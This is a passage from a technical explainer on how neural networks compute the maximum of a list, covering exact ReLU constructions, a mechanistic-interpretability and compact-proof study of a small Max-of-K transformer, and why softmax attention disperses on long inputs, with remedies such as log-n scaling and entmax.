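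Each operation in the network corresponds to an operation on shapes. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other. Taking the larger of two functions corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both shapes. One hidden layer can make line segments and add them into slanted boxes. A second can join a slanted box to a single point to make a pyramid. The proof has to build the simplex from such pyramids, which it may add or subtract.

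Four numbers are enough to show the idea, although a tournament could handle them too. A tetrahedron and a suitable pyramid on a parallelogram fit together along a triangular face to form a prism. The prism is the sum of a triangle and a line segment. Since the tetrahedron and the pyramid overlap in the shared triangle, the tetrahedron equals the prism plus the shared triangle minus the pyramid. In terms of functions:

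max(a, b, c, d) = max(a, b, c) + ReLU(d − a) + max(b, c, d) − max(d, max(b, c) + ReLU(d − a))

For the numbers 2, 5, 1 and 4, this gives 5 + 2 + 5 − 7 = 5. Apart from the pyramid in the last term, the right-hand side contains only flatter shapes, which correspond to maxima of fewer numbers.

For longer lists, one pyramid is not enough. Brunck and colleagues add and subtract many overlapping pyramids and show that the unwanted parts cancel exactly. Only flatter shapes remain to be corrected, and they have already handled those in the proof for shorter lists. The same two layers compute all the pieces in parallel, so a longer list makes the network wider but no deeper.

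### The cost in width and precision

For n numbers, this construction uses n!·2ⁿ⁻² pyramids before any corrections, which is 11,520 for six numbers. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives a smaller version with n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units in the first hidden layer, but the width of the second still grows exponentially, with an exponent of order n log n. For six numbers, the layers have widths of 22 and 315,872, compared with 17 and 41 for the hexagon network, so the general construction is much wider than necessary, at least for short lists. No one has proved that the second layer's width has to grow with n.

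Zimmermann cites a bound by Lu (2026), under which the first layer needs at least n(n − 1)/2 − 4n/3 units, with the last term rounded down. For 1,000 numbers that is 498,167 units, over 160 times as many as in the whole tournament. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) uses graph theory to prove lower bounds on width for networks of fixed depth.

The weights also need more precision. By the bound of Averkov, Hojny and Merkert, if a prime p divides none of the weights' denominators, a network with two hidden layers can compute the maximum of at most p² numbers. For 1,000 numbers, every prime up to 31 must therefore divide at least one denominator, which makes the common denominator at least 200 billion. The construction by Brunck and colleagues for n numbers divides by n!. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, points out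 that no two-layer construction is known to have a total size, counting every digit of every weight, that grows polynomially with n.

The same bound applies to networks on real computers, because they store weights as binary fractions, whose denominators have no factor of 3. A network with two hidden layers can therefore only approximate the maximum of more than nine numbers, even if its arithmetic is exact.

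### Approximating the maximum

Approximating the maximum can take far fewer layers. If the inputs stay within fixed bounds, even one hidden layer can come as close to the maximum as one likes, provided it is wide enough. A simple design with two hidden layers counts levels. Suppose all the numbers lie between 0 and 10. For each level t = 0, 1, …, 9, the first layer computes ReLU(xᵢ − t) for every number xᵢ. The second layer adds up the results for each level and caps the total at 1, which takes two units per level. The output is the sum of the capped totals.

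For the inputs 2, 5, 1 and 4, levels 0 to 4 contribute 1 each and the others contribute nothing, so the output is 5. The result is exact for whole numbers and otherwise too high by less than 1. Halving the distance between levels halves the largest possible error but doubles the width. With ten levels, handling 1,000 numbers requires 10,020 units.

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) measured the error as an average over random inputs. They showed that, by this measure, a network can approximate the maximum of n values with a width proportional to n and a depth that grows only as log log n.

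### Looking for a tournament inside a network

The absence of a tournament in a trained network is no evidence that the network does not compute a maximum. In a tournament, one layer finds the maximum of each pair and the next finds the maximum of each group of four. The hexagon network departs from this pattern after its first layer. The 39 combinations in its second layer are differences between sums of pairwise maxima, and none of them is the maximum of a larger group, yet the network's output is correct for every possible input. In the level-counting network, no unit even receives the difference between two candidates.

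These theorems concern what a network can represent with the right weights, not what training finds. Training might never arrive at a formula whose many large terms must cancel exactly. Such a formula is also unnecessary in most cases, since a trained network is usually judged on approximate answers to a limited range of inputs.

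## A one-layer transformer trained to output the largest of four numbers

None of the exact networks above was produced by training. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to find a maximum and worked out from the weights how the models do it. They then tested this explanation by using it to prove that the models are accurate.

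The task, called Max-of-K, is to output the largest of K whole numbers. In the main experiment, K is 4 and the numbers run from 0 to 63. Each model has one attention head, no ReLU layer and 8,320 weights. It represents each number as a vector of 32 entries and adds a learned vector for the number's position in the list. The last number supplies the query, and the head attends to all four numbers, including the last. The model then gives each of the 64 possible answers a score, and ordinary code picks the answer with the highest score.

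Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points. They trained each one on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of all possible lists. A model that only stored answers could not do this, since its training left out most of the lists.

### Attention scores that rise with size

The QK circuit gives an attention score to each pair of a query number and an attended number, in a 64-by-64 table with one row per query number. In the trained models, all the rows are nearly the same, and the scores rise steadily along each row. The score therefore depends on the size of the attended number and hardly at all on the query number, which is the last in the list.

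The score rises by 1.236 per unit on average, so softmax gives each number about e^1.236, or 3.44, times the weight of the number one below it. A softmax over the numbers themselves would give the same weights at a temperature of 0.81.

Gross and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simpler tables. Each entry of a simpler table is a row factor times a column factor times a common strength, the singular value. The largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the next about 13, so a single simple table accounts for almost everything. Its row factors are all close to 0.124, and its column factors rise with the attended number. The attention score of a number t is then

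7,800 × 0.124 × c(t) / √32 ≈ 171 · c(t)

where c(t) is the column factor and √32 is the fixed temperature mentioned in the first section. A step of 1.236 in the score corresponds to a step of about 0.007 in c(t). The order of the list has little effect. Setting the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero changes the mean accuracy from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The OV circuit gives a second table, which shows how much each attended number adds to each of the 64 output scores. On average, a number adds about 21.7 more to its own score than to the others, so the head in effect copies what it attends to. Copying becomes unreliable for numbers below about 7, which can add more to another number's score than to their own. This seldom matters, because all four numbers are below 7 in only one list in 7,000. The last number also affects the output directly, through the connection that skips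 the attention head, but this adds only about 2.5 to a typical output score.

These measurements are enough to build an idealised model, in which attention scores rise by exactly 1.236 per unit and each number adds 21.7 times its attention weight to its own output score. For the list 12, 15, 11, 14, the weights are 0.019, 0.756, 0.005 and 0.220. The output score is 16.4 for 15 and 4.8 for 14, so the model outputs 15 by a wide margin.

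### When the runner-up appears more than once

The head adds up the contributions of repeated numbers. In the idealised model, the output score of a number t is proportional to

(copies of t in the list) × e^(1.236·t)

Several copies of the second-largest number can therefore beat a single copy of the largest. The table shows how close this comes to happening.

| List | Weight on the largest number | Total weight on the runner-up | Output |
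|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 48, 48, 48 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50 |
| 50, 49, 48, 47 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 50 |
| 50, 49, 49, 48 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 50 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 50 |
| 50, 49, 49, 49, 49 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 49 |

With three 49s, the idealised model still outputs 50, but 50's output score is only 1.5 higher than 49's. The direct connection, which the idealised model leaves out, typically contributes more than that, so a trained model could get such a list wrong. A fourth 49 would change the output to 49 if the scores stayed the same. A number two below the largest would have to appear 12 times to be the output, and a number three below would have to appear 41 times.

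For a number to outweigh three copies of the number just below it, the score has to rise by more than ln 3, or about 1.10, per unit. The learned rise of 1.236 is slightly more than this. Only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists contain a number and three copies of the one just below it, so a model would see about six of them during training.

### What training supplied and what was already there

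These models meet the definition of learned comparison because they output 49 when the other numbers are 48, 47 and 30, but not when one of the others is 50, even though 49 has the same attention score in both lists.

The QK circuit, however, scores each number separately, and no unit computes a difference between two candidates, such as the a − b in the pairwise ReLU formula. The last number supplies the query, so the circuit could have compared each number with it, but in the trained models the query has almost no effect on the scores. Only the softmax relates the scores to one another, by dividing each weight by the total.

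This division scales everything the head adds to the 64 output scores by the same factor, so in the idealised model the highest output score would still be the highest without it. Each number t would add e^(1.236·t) to its own output score, whatever else was in the list, and the comparison would take place when ordinary code picked the highest score. In practice the division is needed to keep the values manageable, since e^(1.236·63) is close to 10³⁴.

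Training therefore produced the copying and a common scale on which larger numbers score higher. The operations that compare numbers on this scale existed before training. This is still a learned comparison, but a weaker kind than a trained circuit in which candidates act on one another.

### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation based on plots and averages may leave out something important. Gross and colleagues therefore asked how much accuracy they could guarantee using the explanation, and how long the proof would have to be. Each of their proofs has two parts: a theorem that holds for any weights, and a computation that takes one model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy. They measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the computation.

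The longest proof runs the model on every possible list and returns the exact accuracy, without using any understanding of how the model works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. In an interview by Filan (2025), *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross said that it takes a minute or so for four numbers. But each extra number multiplies the count of possible lists by 64. For lists of twenty numbers, this method would need about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train the language model GPT-3.

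A much shorter proof checks only lists with at most three different numbers. To see why this is enough, leave positions aside and take any wrong answer. It beats the right answer when

Σᵢ exp(sᵢ) · (vᵢ + d) > 0

Here sᵢ is the attention score of the i-th number in the list, vᵢ is how much copying that number favours the wrong answer over the right one, and d is the same quantity for the direct connection. Each number contributes its own term to the sum. Suppose the terms for 12 and 11 together made the sum for the list 12, 15, 11, 14 greater than zero. Replacing both 12 and 11 with whichever has the larger term would make the sum at least as large. A model that gives the right answer for both 12, 15, 12, 14 and 11, 15, 11, 14 must therefore give the right answer for 12, 15, 11, 14.

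Gross and colleagues proved a version of this argument that accounts for positions. It only requires checking combinations of the largest number, the last number and one other number. Since there are at most 64³ such combinations, they call this the cubic proof. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an accuracy of 0.953 on average. For models trained on lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, it certified 0.941, 0.914 and 0.884 in under two minutes.

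The cubic proof uses very little of the explanation. Gross told Filan that it only requires knowing that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The sub-cubic proofs also need the fact that larger numbers get more attention, because they have too little compute to check every combination of three numbers. They use a minimum gap g and treat all the numbers that are at least g below the largest as one group. They assume the strongest pull on attention and the most harmful copying found in the group, even if these belong to different numbers. They count a list as wrong if it contains a number closer to the largest than g, apart from copies of the largest itself.

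| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with the QK table reduced to its main directions | 2²² | 0.675 | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with the QK matrices never multiplied together | 2²¹ | 0.316 | 2¹² |

The last column estimates how many values a proof has to look up because it doesn't explain them. For brute force, these are the 64 output scores on each of the 2²⁴ lists. In the last two proofs, the computation needed to check the QK circuit grows more slowly with the size of the model, but checking the OV circuit takes as much computation as before, so the total still grows at the same rate as in the basic sub-cubic proof.

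### What the missing accuracy means

A certified accuracy of 0.70 does not mean that the models fail on 30% of lists. Brute force shows that on average they fail on fewer than one in a thousand. Near-ties probably account for much of the difference. The share of lists in which every number other than the largest is at least g below it is about

((65 − g)/64)⁴

For g = 6 this is 0.72, so a proof that needed a gap of 6 everywhere could certify at most 0.72, even if it handled all the other lists perfectly. This is only a rough guide, because the actual proofs choose g separately for each kind of list.

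Only the proofs need such a large gap, because they have to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. The QK circuit looks like noise once its main directions are removed. Before the division by √32, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainder of the circuit changes the difference between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, about a quarter of that. Gross told Filan that replacing the whole circuit with its single dominant direction probably makes the model slightly better.

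However, establishing the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out four matrices, which takes more computation than the shortest proofs allow. These proofs instead bound the noise in each matrix separately and assume that the errors combine in the most harmful way. The table shows how this affects the bound.

| Method | Largest possible change in a score difference | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
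|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the matrices and look | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Best method that avoids the full product | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four matrices | 43 | 6 |
| Method whose cost is proportional to the number of weights | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 390 |

With a bound of 97, a proof cannot rule out that a number 14 below the largest gets as much attention as the largest. The bound of 2,732 is useless, because the numbers only range from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, and suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

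Part of the accuracy is therefore lost because the proof must guarantee the worst case, and this loss would remain even if the explanation left out nothing important. Some of the loss also depends on how skilfully someone writes the proof. For example, an algebraic trick for bounding sums raised the certified accuracy of the basic sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

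The explanation of the OV circuit also has a gap. The circuit has to copy 64 different numbers through vectors of only 32 entries, so the numbers cannot all have independent directions. Gross and colleagues could show that the copying works but not how the weights achieve it, and all their proofs had to multiply out the OV matrices in full. They take the weak bounds as a sign that their understanding is incomplete.

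The results give some support to using bounds as a measure of understanding. Among proofs of the same length, certified accuracy was higher for models whose QK circuit was closer to a single direction, the models that the explanation fits best. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how close the circuit was to a single direction accounted for about 41% of the variation between models. Across proofs of different lengths, however, those that use more understanding are shorter but certify lower accuracy. To judge an explanation by its bound, one must therefore also consider the length of the proof.

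### Proofs about other networks

Compact proofs are most useful as a test when there are rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, which earlier researchers had explained in conflicting ways. It offers a more complete explanation, which gave tighter bounds with less computation than the earlier ones when each was converted into a proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to networks with a ReLU layer, which the Max-of-K models lack. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a general test of explanations, in which a tight bound is evidence of accuracy and a short proof is evidence of simplicity.

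Scaling up has been difficult because each model and task has needed a handwritten proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which Gross co-wrote, shows how one could in principle generate proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in several layers of a network as a combination of a few features at a time. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model, the errors were too large for a meaningful bound on the whole model, but bounds within a single ReLU layer were meaningful.

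Automatic solvers have met a similar limit. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified circuits for matching quotation marks and brackets in a transformer of about 8,000 parameters, nearly the same size as the Max-of-K models. In a model the size of GPT-2, which has over 100 million parameters, Somani had to replace attention heads with explicit programs before a solver could verify the quotation-mark circuit. That result covers only 1,280 prompts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), methods based on proofs and on verification still work only on small models.

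The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, is pursuing a goal that does not require worst-case guarantees. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this goal as understanding a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an early success for wide feedforward networks with random weights. Its method estimates a network's average output without running the network, and does so more accurately than sampling. Such a method does not have to assume that noise combines in the worst possible way, but it gives an estimate instead of a guarantee, and ARC has not yet extended the result to trained networks.

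## One softmax attention head as the list gets longer

The head in the four-number model only had to weigh the largest number against three others. Softmax weights sum to one, so each item added to a list reduces the weight on the others. How much weight the top item keeps depends on the length of the list and on how far its score is above the other scores.

Take n items and call the top score s. The top item contributes e^s to the softmax total, and each of the other n − 1 items contributes at most e^(s − gap). Dividing by e^s gives

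weight on the top item ≥ 1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−gap))

The two sides are equal when all the other items tie for second place. At a temperature T other than 1, gap/T takes the place of the gap. Solving for the gap shows what is enough to keep the weight at p or above:

gap ≥ ln(n − 1) + ln(p/(1 − p))

| Items in the list | Gap for a weight of 0.5 | Gap for 0.9 | Gap for 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 7.3 |
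| 1,024 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 11.5 |
| 16,384 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 18.4 |

Each doubling of the list adds only about 0.7 to the required gap, but a trained head's weights are fixed, so its scores don't spread further apart to suit a longer list.

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of scores (the highest minus the lowest) in the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the spread averaged 5.69. With that spread, the top item's weight can be at most 0.95 among 16 items, 0.23 among 1,000, and 0.07 among the file's 4,000 tokens. The weight reaches these limits only if all the other items are tied for the lowest score, and the runner-up usually scores well above that. Spreads vary a great deal between heads. The widest in Gemma 2B was 14.78, which would allow a weight of up to 0.998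 on the same file and 0.72 among a million tokens.

### The dispersion theorem

If the spread of the scores is at most δ for lists of every length, each item's weight lies between two limits:

e^(−δ/T) / n ≤ weight ≤ e^(δ/T) / n

The upper limit holds because the highest score is at most δ above any other, so each of the n terms in the softmax total is at least e^(−δ/T) times the largest term. For δ = 5.69 and T = 1, the limit is 296/n, so no item can have more than 1% of the weight once the list passes 29,600 items.

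Veličković and colleagues proved that such a δ exists for every attention head in a large class of transformers: those with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers, attention over the whole input and a fixed temperature above zero. The vectors for a finite vocabulary fit inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous feedforward layer maps such a region to another one, and attention takes weighted averages, which cannot leave the region spanned by the vectors they average. Queries, keys and scores therefore stay within limits that do not depend on n.

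This causes errors when the network must distinguish a list of n copies of b from a list in which a larger item, a, replaces one copy. As n grows, the weight on a shrinks until the computer's arithmetic cannot tell it from zero. The head's output is then the same for both lists, so the network must get one of them wrong.

The theorem limits the weight on each single item, but not the combined weight on all copies of the largest value. In a long random list from a finite vocabulary, the largest value appears many times. With the scores of the four-number model, which rise by 1.236 per unit, these copies would together keep about 0.71 of the weight however long the list became. The head is certain to fail eventually only if the largest value stays rare while the number of values close to it grows.

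### Finding the maximum among thousands of items

Veličković and colleagues tested a small network on a task without repeats. Each item has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The network must name the class of the item with the highest priority, which guessing would get right 10% of the time. A feedforward network processes each item, one attention head combines the results, and a second feedforward network outputs the class. The training lists had 5 to 16 items.

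| Items | Accuracy | With adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Priorities can take infinitely many values, but they stay between 0 and 1, which bounds the scores just as a finite vocabulary does.

The task is harder than the formula for a fixed gap implies, because the gaps shrink as more items are placed between 0 and 1. If the items were evenly spaced and the score rose linearly with priority, the top item's weight would be about 1 − e^(−δ/(n + 1)). To reach a weight of 0.9, the spread δ would have to be about 39 for 16 items and 2,360 for 1,024. The required spread grows in proportion to the length of the list, whereas with a fixed gap it would grow only logarithmically.

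Adaptive temperature, the remedy in the last column, is applied to a trained network. It first computes the softmax and measures the entropy of the weights, which is 0 when one item has all the weight and ln n when all n items share it equally. If the entropy is above 0.5, it lowers the temperature by an amount read from a fitted curve and computes the softmax again. It keeps the temperature above zero because the wrong item sometimes has the highest score, and at zero temperature the right item would then get no weight. Veličković and colleagues fitted the curve to only those cases, since zero is the best temperature whenever the right item has the highest score.

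Adaptive temperature brings small gains on this task, but it helped Gemma 2B more clearly on others. When the researchers fine-tuned the model with it on thirty textbook algorithms written out as text, the model did better on nearly all of them than a version with ordinary softmax.

They also gave Gemma 2B a prompt asking for the maximum of a sequence and plotted the entropy of the heads in its first layer as the sequence grew. The heads spread their attention more widely on longer sequences. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence about how the model finds a maximum, since nobody showed that any of these heads selects the largest number.

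### Too little weight or the wrong order

A head can fail on a long list because the right item has the highest score but gets too little weight, or because another item scores higher. Lowering the temperature fixes the first problem but worsens the second. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) separated the two.

To study the loss of attention weight separately from ranking errors, Mohsenvand set a layer's parameters by hand for the card game SET. The layer must judge whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. A completing pair always scores 1.5 higher than the nearest miss, so the layer never ranks them wrongly. It still makes errors from 48 cards on if its temperature was tuned for 8 cards, and from 256 on if it was tuned for 32. If the inverse temperature 1/T grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs, the layer is right on every deal up to 364 cards,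 as the formula for a fixed gap predicts.

In the max-retrieval task, a head can also fail by scoring items in the wrong order. Mohsenvand's softmax networks learned scores with errors of a few thousandths of the priority range. These errors matter little with 16 items, where the top two priorities are about 0.06 apart on average. With 4,096 items, the average gap is 0.00024, at least ten times smaller than the errors, so the wrong item can get the highest score. At zero temperature, the head then puts all its weight on that item.

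Another of Mohsenvand's networks compares priorities inside the layer and counts the rivals that outrank each item. With the soft count used in training, its accuracy falls to 42% at 4,096 items. With the same weights and the count taken at zero temperature, it is right on at least 99.96% of lists of every size, so it had learned the comparisons correctly and its errors came only from the soft count. A version trained with hard comparisons from the start is right on at least 99.95% of lists up to 16,384 items, for all ten random starting points. The full layer keeps a state for every pair of items, and its computation grows with the cube of the number of items.

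Both faults also appear in a language model. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on collections of 256 documents to name the document that answers a query. As the collection grew to 10,000, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and on one standard set of queries the model named the right document only 0.2% of the time. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, so much of the information was present but carried too little weight. The heads' rankings also got worse as the collection grew. Scaling the attention scores with the logarithm of the collection's size and letting some layers attend to fewer documents raised the success rate to 20.0%, almost level with a conventional search method built on the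 same model.

### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Scaling with log n has a simple explanation. If one multiplies every score by c·ln n, then e^(−gap) becomes n^(−c·gap), and the guarantee for the top item is

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·n^(−c·gap))

Suppose the scores are multiplied by c·ln n, where n is the number of items, and the largest score originally exceeds the others by a fixed gap. When c·gap = 1.5, the weight on the largest item rises from 0.81 at 16 items to 0.97 at 1,024 and 0.99 at 16,384. When c·gap = 0.5, it falls from 0.21 at 16 items to 0.03 at 1,024. The method therefore works for gaps above 1/c and fails for smaller ones. Chiang and Cholak tried it in 2022, and Nakanishi made it into a general replacement for softmax, called Scalable-Softmax, in 2025. Both found that it helped models on inputs longer than those in training.

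Some such change is unavoidable. Hahn proved in 2020 that changing one input symbol changes the output of a soft-attention transformer by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the input length. The proof assumes fixed weights, bounded position embeddings (the vectors that encode where an item stands) and layers that magnify differences by at most a fixed factor. Hard attention has no such limit, which matters to anyone who compiles a program written for hard attention into a real transformer.

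Yang and colleagues worked out how low the temperature has to be. Let the gap be the smallest difference between the top score and any lower score, over all inputs of length n. If the input vectors stay bounded, soft attention with the same weights closely approximates hard attention when 1/T is of order

(1/gap) · ln(n/gap)

As the list length n grows, the inverse temperature 1/T needs to grow only as ln n if the gap between the two highest priorities stays constant, but as n·ln n if the gap shrinks as 1/n. Real-valued priorities can be arbitrarily close together, so no temperature above zero is low enough for every list.

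A network can also get this effect with an ordinary softmax. If the position embedding includes the number n, the query matrix can multiply each query by n, which also multiplies every score by n. On long lists, the network then has to handle larger numbers than it did in training.

Position encodings can also reduce the gap. Many language models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) analyses a hand-built head that retrieves an item by its content. The gap between this head's two highest scores stays away from zero without rotary encoding, but can shrink with it as the input gets longer.

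Soft attention gives tied items equal weights at any temperature. To make it choose a single winner, Yang and colleagues add a small bonus for position. For scores that are either tied or at least 1 apart, they replace the score sⱼ of the item at position j by

2γn · (sⱼ + j/(2n)) = 2γn·sⱼ + γj

where γ is a number that sets how sharp the choice is. In the list 2, 5, 1, 5, with γ = 3, the new scores are 51, 126, 33 and 132. The last item gets a weight of 0.998. The bonus is too small to lift a lower item above a higher one, and subtracting it would favour the first of the tied items. The error in the weighted sum is at most 4e^(−γ) times the largest value, which is below ¼ for γ = 3 and so small enough for the ramp in the first section to remove when the values are 0 and 1.

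The rule for ties that softmax attention imitates affects what the network can compute. Strobl, Angluin and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers as Transducers* that hard attention with a single winner cannot reverse a string or write it out twice, whereas hard attention that divides its weight equally among ties can do both. Equal division lets a head compute averages, from which later layers can recover counts.

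### How training sharpens a head

The spread of a head's scores is at most twice the product of four numbers: the largest singular value of the query matrix, that of the key matrix, the length of the vector that produces the query, and the length of the longest vector that produces a key. Many transformers keep the lengths of these vectors roughly constant, so a head needs larger weights to sharpen its attention. In the max-retrieval network, the spread of the scores and the size of the weights grew together during training, even though training penalised large weights.

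Merrill and colleagues studied this growth in 2021 and found that the weights of the language model T5 kept growing during training. Doubling both the query and key matrices quadruples every score, which has the same effect as dividing the temperature by four. They also proved that a transformer whose weights all grow in proportion approaches a "saturated" transformer, which uses hard attention split equally among the positions tied for the highest score.

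In practice, the sharpening slows long before that. The slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own score is w(1 − w), which is 0.25 at w = 0.5 but only 0.01 at w = 0.99. If all the other items have equal scores, a head that has reached a weight of 0.99 on lists of 16 has a gap of 7.3 between the top score and the rest, and training on such lists hardly widens it. The same gap among 16,384 items gives a weight of only 0.08. Veličković and colleagues suggest this shrinking slope as one reason why the spreads in Gemma are modest. Another is mislabelled training data, which penalises overconfident predictions.

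Larger weights sharpen the ranking a head already has. In 2023, Tarzanagh and colleagues studied which ranking training produces in a simplified attention layer that has to select one token from each input. Under certain conditions, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles on a max-margin solution. For a given size of weights, this direction maximizes the smallest gap between a selected token and its rivals across all the training inputs. Support vector machines, an older classification method, use the same criterion.

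*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) describes a one-head model with rotary encoding that learns to retrieve the token a fixed distance back. With softmax, the weight on that token depends on a margin that is the same at every length. If the model uses raw scores instead, training determines the scores only for distances in the training data, and the wider versions of the model fail at other distances. The constant margin helps, but it does not prevent dispersion, because the margin needed to keep the weight on one token grows with ln n.

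Long inputs can also weaken selection during training. According to *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025), when the inputs are random and normally distributed, both the output and the training gradients of softmax attention approach those of linear attention as the prompt grows. Linear attention uses the raw scores as weights, so it has no exponential to favour the largest score. Real text is not normally distributed, and the result does not rule out a head learning to select from long prompts in which one item stands far above the rest.

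### Weights that reach exactly zero

Softmax gives every item some weight, and thousands of tiny weights add up. Entmax, a family of functions that includes softmax as a limiting case, can give an item exactly zero:

weight of item i = ReLU((α − 1)·sᵢ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The number α sets how strongly entmax favours high scores, and τ is the threshold that makes the weights sum to one. As α approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax. For α = 2, it subtracts τ from every score and sets negative results to zero, much as one step of MAXNET does.

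For example, the scores 1, 2.5, 0.5 and 2 give a threshold of 1.75 and weights of 0, 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Adding a million items with scores below 1.75 would not change these weights. In general, the top item gets all the weight if its score exceeds the next highest by at least 1/(α − 1), whatever the length of the list. The required gap is 2 for α = 1.5 and 0.067 for α = 16. If the gap is smaller, the leading items share the weight and the output is a blend of their values.

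Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, tested entmax on the same max-retrieval task. They also designed an adaptive version that multiplies the scores by

δ + β·(ln n)^γ

where δ, β and γ are now numbers that control the scaling. The head can learn β and γ, but on this task Vasylenko and colleagues tried several fixed values of γ. The table shows their results beside those of Veličković and colleagues.

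| Method | 16 items | 1,024 items | 4,096 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (Veličković and colleagues) | 98.6% | 53.8% | 22.6% |
| Adaptive temperature | 98.6% | 57.7% | 24.9% |
| Softmax trained at temperature 0.0004 | 99.2% | 71.4% | 43.4% |
| Scores scaled with log n | 99.4% | 74.7% | 44.7% |
| Softmax over the top two scores only | 99.4% | 75.3% | 48.3% |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 99.4% | 65.1% | 36.8% |
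| Entmax, α = 16 | 99.6% | 82.8% | 53.4% |
| Entmax, α = 64 | 99.1% | 64.6% | 28.1% |
| Adaptive entmax, α = 1.5, γ = 3 | 99.6% | 85.9% | 62.7% |

A larger α helps up to a point, but if α is too large, the weights collapse onto one item so early that training has no gradient to follow. The comparison with the first two rows somewhat favors the newer methods, because Vasylenko and colleagues report the best of several runs on their synthetic tasks, while Veličković and colleagues report the average of ten.

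Even adaptive entmax gets more than a third of the lists of 4,096 items wrong. It can give zero weight to the many items that score far below the top, but this doesn't help when the head scores the second-highest priority above the highest. Mohsenvand's layer does much better on this task because it compares priorities with one another, so it doesn't need a single scale of scores precise enough to separate them all.

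In language models, entmax without the scaling helped a lot on some tests and very little on others. Vasylenko and colleagues trained models with 420 million parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens, then tested whether they could find a piece of information hidden in longer texts. On the harder of two such tests, with texts of about 4,000 tokens, the softmax model found it 4.8% of the time and the entmax model 64.8%. On the easier test, with texts of about 16,000 tokens, softmax succeeded 0.8% of the time and entmax 1.2%. Scaling the scores with log n raised softmax to 75.2% on this easier test, and adaptive entmax reached 97.4%.

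### The nearest neighbour and the ones after it

A sharper head helps only when the task requires picking a single item. In K-nearest-neighbour prediction, the network sees labelled examples and must give a new point the most common label among the K examples closest to it. For K = 1, a softmax head that scores examples by closeness works, and Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a one-layer transformer can learn it. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that the same approach fails for every odd K above 1 if there are at least K + 2 examples. Whatever its weights, the one-layer transformer mislabels some input in which the distances are clearly different.

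The shape of the exponential function makes the difficulty easy to see for K = 3. Suppose the four nearest examples have evenly spaced scores, so that their weights are proportional to 1, r, r² and r³ for some r below 1. Let the first and fourth have the label +1 and the second and third the label −1. The correct answer is −1, by two votes to one. But the +1 labels have more weight at every temperature, because

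(1 + r³) − (r + r²) = (1 − r)·(1 − r²) > 0

A low temperature gives the nearest example nearly all the weight, and a high one gives the fourth nearest almost as much as the third. No temperature in between gives the three nearest examples equal weight and the rest none. If all the more distant examples also have the label +1, their weight only adds to the error.

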